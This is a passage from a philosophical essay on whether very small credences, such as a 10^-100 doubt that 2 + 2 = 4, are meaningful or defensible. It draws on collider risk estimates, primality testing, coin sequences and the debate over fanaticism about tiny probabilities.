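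This objection is right about minimum values, but it doesn't show that c is zero. A chemist who finds no arsenic in a water sample has shown neither that the sample contains none nor that it contains at least one part per trillion. Similarly, the possibility of an unnoticed malfunction supports the claim that the chance of error is greater than zero, but doesn't show that it is greater than 10^-12 or any other specific positive number.

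*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that any error rate above zero limits how confident people can become. That is true, but a limit with no known value doesn't show that a particular credence is too high.

To show that c is greater than 10^-12, someone would need lower bounds for all three of its factors. Doctors can count people with delusions, which gives some information about m. To learn about h and f, researchers would need to look for people who still believed a false sum after using coins and calculators and being corrected by other people. This research is possible in principle because a doctor can detect a delusion that the sufferer's own checks miss. One genuine case among eight billion people would make the rate about 10^-10.

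Even then, a particular reader could reasonably claim a lower risk. The person in that case would presumably meet disagreement everywhere. A reader who finds that everyone agrees about 2 + 2 could be similarly deluded only if they also imagined the agreement, which would be rarer still. If doctors established only that m is at least 10^-4, c could still be as low as 10^-20, because h × f could still be as low as 10^-16.

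## Is a credence below 10^-100 meaningful or defensible?

No evidence sets a minimum chance of error, so people who are very sure that 2 + 2 = 4 may wonder why they shouldn't put their chance of being wrong at 10^-100, or one in a googol. That is about the chance of correctly predicting 332 fair coin flips in a row.

### What such a number could mean

A credence is usually interpreted through the price a person would pay for a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 trillion, roughly a year of the whole world's output, if 2 + 2 turns out not to be 4. The ticket is worth 10^-86 dollars to someone with a credence of 10^-100 in that outcome, and 10^-16 dollars to someone with a credence of 10^-30. Neither would pay a cent for it. For a cent to be a fair price at 10^-100, the prize would have to be $10^98. It is also unclear how anyone would settle the bet, since both sides would have to agree on how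 to count the money after finding that 2 + 2 is not 4.

Choosing between two bets works better than naming a price. Offer someone the same prize either if the sum is wrong or if 332 flips of a fair coin come up in an order they have named. Someone whose credence in an error is below 10^-100 should choose the coins, and someone whose credence is 10^-30 should choose the sum. That is a real difference between them, although neither expects to win. (They have to take it for granted that nobody will rig the coin, because even a very small chance of that would be far larger than 10^-100.)

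Frequencies are less helpful for understanding such a credence. An error rate of 10^-100 means one expected mistake in 10^100 answers. If everyone alive answered a question every second for 80 years, it would take about 5 × 10^80 such populations to produce that many answers.

About 332 bits of evidence are enough to overcome a credence of 10^-100, though, and that is an ordinary amount. Anyone can collect it in half an hour by flipping a coin 332 times and writing down the results. Before the flips, their credence in that exact sequence should have been about 10^-100, and afterwards they are nearly certain of it.

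So the number does mean something, but it is hard to justify. For the coins, people can test that each flip lands heads about half the time and that one flip doesn't affect the next, and then multiply 332 halves together. But nobody has a list of 332 unrelated things that would all have to go wrong for 2 + 2 = 4 to be a mistake.

### Inside and outside an argument

The main case against tiny credences is that the reasoning behind them is never reliable enough. In *Confidence Levels Inside and Outside an Argument* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the internal probability, which holds if the model is sound. The external probability is what a person should believe after allowing that the model may be unsound:

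P = P(sound) × internal + P(unsound) × fallback

A person's fallback is the probability they would give a claim if they knew that the argument about it was worthless. If an argument is 99% likely to be sound and puts a claim's probability at 10^-100, and the fallback is 0.5, the claim's external probability is about 0.005. Changing 10^-100 to 10^-1000 barely affects this result, because nearly all of the 0.005 comes from the 1% chance that the argument is unsound. An argument that is 99% likely to be sound can therefore lower a claim's probability to about a hundredth of the fallback at most.

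Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who put the odds against life arising without a creator at 10^4,478,296 to 1. The arithmetic may have been correct for a model in which the parts of a living thing fall together at random. But if there was even one chance in a thousand that this model was wrong, and a 0.5 probability in that case that life arose without a creator, the creationist should have given that view at least one chance in 2,000. Someone who really held the stated credence would need nearly 15 million bits of evidence to reach even odds.

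With a proof, the internal probability that the theorem is false is zero, so all the doubt comes from the chance that the proof is unsound. The formula limits how far an argument can reduce a probability, but it doesn't set the starting probability. Someone who learned that the ten-line derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 contained a mistake would still have coins, calculators and other people to go by. If that evidence left them with a doubt of one in a billion, a derivation that was 99% likely to be sound would reduce it to one in 100 billion. To get from even odds to 10^-100, they would need about 50 such arguments whose failures were independent. The chance of a fault common to all of them would keep the doubt well above that.

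*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific reports about catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

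The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Biomedical journals retract about six papers in every 100,000, but researchers who allowed for the light scrutiny most journals receive estimated the rate at between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Papers can also contain serious flaws that nobody notices, or that don't lead to a retraction.

*Probing the Improbable* used the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth as its test case. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that one kind of disaster had a probability below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being unsound, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. The safety case did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth and Moon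 having survived natural collisions of the same kind, which only people on a surviving planet could observe. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, corrected for it, and still found the risk to be below 10^-12 per year.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of much smaller probabilities for the Large Hadron Collider, below 10^-40 for a disaster involving black holes. If the reasoning behind that figure had one chance in 10,000 of being unsound, and the chance of disaster in that case were one in a billion, the risk would be 10^-13, which is 10^27 times as large as 10^-40.

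Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that Mangano objected to this kind of argument from Ord because anyone could claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake about anything. Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that endanger humanity's existence. That restriction tells us when the extra work is worth doing, but the formula applies to everything, so Mangano's objection needs another answer. Ord and colleagues discuss the case of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but the same is true of holding on to it, and there is no reason to think that either is more dangerous.

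I think this shows that the fallback matters as much as the chance of a flaw. If a collider safety report is flawed, a specific danger hasn't been ruled out, but a flaw in somebody's reasoning about pencils leaves the world about as safe as before. Ord and colleagues admit that the fallback is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and it is even harder to estimate for 2 + 2 = 4.

Independent checks on the arithmetic may miss an error in the formulas behind it. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's account of checking a wartime calculation of the probability that a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct, but he couldn't vouch for the physical formulas, because nobody had done experiments at the energies involved.

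### A prime number with an error below 10^-50

A computer can produce probabilities this small without any physics. The fastest tests for whether a large number is prime have some chance of error, which repeating the test reduces. One round of the Rabin–Miller test passes a composite (non-prime) number at most a quarter of the time. After 84 rounds, the stated chance of passing one is below 10^-50.

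*Too good to be true* compares figures of this kind with the chance that a stray cosmic ray changes the program. In a simple program for testing primes, the instructions for reporting "prime" and "not prime" differ by one bit, so flipping that bit can make the program report every odd number as prime. Based on Google's records of memory failures, a given bit has about a 2.6 × 10^-13 chance of flipping in a month. If the program has been in memory that long, then after about 21 rounds of testing this fault is as likely as a composite number passing by chance, and the other 63 rounds add almost no assurance.

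Engineers can lower this limit. Memory with a single check bit, inspected ten times a second, would reduce the chance of an unnoticed flip to about 10^-33 a month, and stronger error correction would reduce it to around 10^-53. At that point, a programming mistake is far more likely than an unnoticed flip. The figure of 10^-50 correctly describes how often the test would be unlucky on a perfect machine, but it isn't the probability that the number on the screen is composite.

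### Too many wrong answers

Despite these examples, no minimum credence, such as 10^-20 or 10^-100, can work as a general rule, as 2 + 2 itself shows.

Wrong answers to 2 + 2, such as 5, 6 and 7, exclude one another, so a person's credences in them can't add up to more than that person's total doubt that the answer is 4. There are 10^100 whole numbers with at most 100 digits. If every wrong answer among them got a credence of 10^-100, their total would be almost exactly 1, leaving almost nothing for 4. If the total doubt is one in a billion, at most 10^91 wrong answers can have a credence of 10^-100 or more. The infinitely many others must have less.

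The argument works just as well for claims about what a person would find. The first answer I will write down after a careful recount can't be both 5 and 6. This answers the objection that somebody whose arithmetic has failed can't rely on the answers to 2 + 2 excluding one another. In the universe that contains only zero, for example, 2 + 2 is 5, 6 and 7.

This rules out a universal floor, but it doesn't justify a credence of 10^-100 in "2 + 2 is something other than 4", which covers all the wrong answers together. If people are wrong about the sum, the answer is presumably more likely to be 3 or 5 than any particular 90-digit number, so a handful of answers could account for most of the total credence.

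### Coins, lotteries and 200 heads

The mathematician Émile Borel held that events of sufficiently small probability never happen. According to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, in a 1939 book he called a probability of 10^-6 negligible on the human scale, 10^-15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^-50 on the cosmic scale. By that standard, a probability of 10^-100 is negligible even on the cosmic scale.

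But anyone who flips a coin 167 times will get a sequence that had less than a 10^-50 chance of coming up, so Borel's principle is only plausible for an event singled out in advance. Even then, it is a rule about what to expect, and people have long disagreed about how literally to take such a rule. In the 1760s Jean d'Alembert thought that a run of 100 heads, which has a probability of about 10^-30, was physically impossible. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries later objected that improbable events are possible, however small their probability.

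Why do coin sequences deserve such tiny credences when safety reports don't? A model of a fair coin can be wrong too. The answer lies in the fallback. Suppose there is one chance in a million that someone has tampered with the coin or is lying about the results, and that half of the people who do this would produce 200 heads. Compare two possible reports of 200 flips:

| Sequence | Probability if fair | Probability if crooked | External probability |
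|---|---|---|---|
| 200 heads | 6 × 10^-61 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| One particular irregular sequence | 6 × 10^-61 | about 3 × 10^-61 | about 6 × 10^-61 |

Both sequences have the same internal probability. But if the flips are rigged, 200 heads is one of the most likely results, whereas a cheat has no more reason to produce this irregular sequence than any other. The possibility of a mistake in the model therefore makes 200 heads nearly 10^54 times as probable, but leaves the probability of the irregular sequence unchanged.

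For the same reason, people who hear of 200 heads are right to suspect a trick. A crooked coin was a remote possibility before the report, but afterwards it is about 10^54 times as likely as a fair one.

Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, explain suspicion of this kind by the length of the outcome's description. Someone could easily have specified "all heads" in advance, but an irregular sequence takes about as long to describe as to write out. Description length isn't the only reason for suspicion, though. They also imagine that the wife of a state lottery's organiser buys three of more than ten million tickets and wins. A stranger with three tickets would have had the same chance, but her win is suspicious because her husband could have arranged it and had less reason to arrange a stranger's.

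They also give the real case of Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who held drawings for the top line on the ballot. Democrats won 40 out of 41. With fair draws between two parties, the chance of 40 or more wins would be about one in 50 billion. The state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure in 1985, but nobody punished Caputo.

A single lottery announcement can raise a tiny credence to a high one. Hallquist discusses an argument by the Christian apologist William Lane Craig, who denies that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Craig points out that people believe an announcement of last night's winning numbers, although the chance of those numbers was perhaps one in a million. Hallquist replies that a miracle is far less probable than that beforehand. One of his commenters gives a better reason. Suppose one announcement in ten is false.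 A false announcement could name any of about a million combinations, so the chance of a false announcement naming this one was only one in ten million. The chance that this combination was drawn and correctly announced was nine in ten million, so a person who hears the announcement should be 90% confident in it. This reasoning doesn't carry over to miracles, because false reports of miracles aren't spread over a million equally likely possibilities.

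The claim "2 + 2 is 739,412" resembles the irregular sequence, since hardly any mental fault would point to that number. But "2 + 2 isn't 4" resembles the 200 heads, because if someone's grasp of arithmetic has failed, the sums they find obvious are exactly the ones that might be false. The chance of a malfunction therefore raises the external probability that 2 + 2 isn't 4, and only a reason to think that such malfunctions almost never spoil simple sums can lower it again.

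### A point, a bound, an interval or zero

Someone with a doubt that small still has to decide how to report it. A single figure, such as 10^-12, is easy to use in a calculation, but it implies more precision than anyone has. It would be strange to insist on 10^-12 rather than 10^-13.

Stating an upper bound is more honest about the evidence. By the rule of three, someone who has made no errors in a million trials can say that their error rate is "below three in a million" without claiming to know more. But a bound isn't a credence, and two people who both state this bound could have credences that differ by a factor of 10^90.

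An interval, such as "between 10^-100 and 10^-6", at least makes the disagreement visible. It also makes it look as though both ends matter equally, and they don't if the person has to settle on one credence. Suppose they spread their credence evenly over 95 possible rates of error, from 10^-6, 10^-7 and 10^-8 down to 10^-100. Their overall doubt is the average of these rates:

(10^-6 + 10^-7 + … + 10^-100) / 95 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-8

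Nine-tenths of the average doubt comes from the highest rate. For the average to be below 10^-100, the person would have to give the rate of 10^-6 a credence below 10^-94, so they would need to be almost as sure of their own reliability as they are of the sum. I think this is the strongest objection to reporting 10^-100 as a credence. A philosopher who thinks a credence can be a range may refuse to take the average, but then "below 10^-100" isn't their credence either.

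If a credence is too small to measure, both zero and any positive figure are made up, but zero can do much more damage. Some people still prefer to write zero because they think a made-up positive figure may as well be left out.

A programmer discovered this while writing software to find genes in bacteria. DNA encodes genes in units of three letters, and the program looked at these units in overlapping runs of three. It multiplied the probabilities of all the runs in a stretch of DNA, once using figures typical of genes and once using figures for the whole genome, and compared the results. There are 262,144 possible runs, and nearly half never occurred in the roughly two million examples the program learned from.

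The programmer tried three probabilities for a run the program had never seen in a gene. Two were small positive numbers, one about 130,000 times the other, and they gave nearly the same results. The third was zero, and with it the program missed hundreds of genes in each genome. If a real gene contained even one unfamiliar run, multiplying by zero erased the evidence from all the others. The factor of 130,000 between the two positive numbers amounted to only 17 bits, which made little difference among hundreds of other terms.

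The parallel is imperfect, since rare runs of DNA do turn up and a false 2 + 2 = 4 presumably never will. The case still shows that giving a possibility a nonzero probability can matter much more than the exact figure. But a small enough positive probability rules it out almost as firmly as zero does. Lowering the initial doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 from 10^-20 to 10^-100 adds about 266 bits to the evidence needed to change someone's mind. No human is likely to collect that much while a trick or a hallucination remains a possible explanation.

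### When the exponent would change a decision

Ordinary decisions don't depend on whether one's doubt that 2 + 2 = 4 is 10^-20 or 10^-100. If a mistake about 2 + 2 would cost a trillion dollars, a doubt of 10^-20 justifies spending up to a millionth of a cent to avoid it. A doubt of 10^-100 justifies spending even less, and any real precaution would cost more than either amount.

Differences among larger probabilities matter far more. Hallquist points out that someone who took a 0.1% chance of death every day would die in less than three years on average. Treating "99.9%" as interchangeable with "practically certain" may therefore be a fatal mistake.

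The exponent matters when the stakes are astronomical. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson describes a donor choosing between two ways to give $2,000. Giving it to one charity would certainly save a life by preventing malaria. The other charity funds research into a form of computing that might, in the far future, support infinitely many happy lives, and the donation has one chance in 10^100 of making it succeed. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By that rule, the donor should fund the research, even if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

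Wilkinson calls this willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a much greater one "fanaticism", and defends it. He accepts that it is counterintuitive, but thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor and that the alternatives are worse.

Arithmetic can enter such a wager directly. Suppose a stranger offers to create 10^120 happy lives if 2 + 2 is 5, in return for one life now. A person whose credence in 2 + 2 = 5 is 10^-100 should expect to gain 10^20 lives and accept. A person whose credence is 10^-130 should expect to gain a ten-billionth of a life and refuse. Nobody has evidence that could tell these credences apart, yet the whole decision depends on them. (Strictly, neither person can work out what the stranger's promise would be worth in a world where 2 + 2 was 5.)

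It is tempting to conclude that expected value is the wrong rule, but replacing it has costs of its own. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of uncertain choices has to do at least one of three unattractive things:

- give up a sure good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain;
- pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk;
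- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Philosophers still disagree about which of these to accept. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues for a less extreme view than fanaticism. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, holds that reason permits a range of attitudes to such gambles and rules out only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and its opposite. In one of his examples, humanity can either have a very good future for certain or take a gamble that has a 10^-100 chance of producing an even better future and otherwise causes immediate extinction. Fanaticism requires taking the gamble if the better future is good enough.

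One simple response is to treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions. The usual counterexample is an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth unless it is deflected. A billion people could each launch a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody launches, although together the missiles would have about a 63% chance of success.

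Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* answers that the missiles have a known chance of success. Many other tiny probabilities reflect a person's uncertainty about the world, and their evidence is too coarse to distinguish between such figures. Ignoring those probabilities is much easier to justify, because the person has no reliable number to use. The threshold is also less arbitrary if it lies at the point where the evidence becomes too coarse. Rounding down in general still faces an objection. Someone who ignores all chances below the threshold has no reason to prefer a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of success to one that costs the same and has half that chance, though the first is clearly better.

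The doubt about 2 + 2 = 4 is on the vague side of this division. No known mechanism makes the sum wrong once in every 10^100 trials, and there is no group of a billion people whose separate doubts about it could add up to something large. A person can ignore the doubt when deciding what to do and still keep a positive credence that the sum is wrong, as Rethink Priorities recommends for rounding down in general. They can then refuse the stranger's offer without choosing between 10^-100 and 10^-130.
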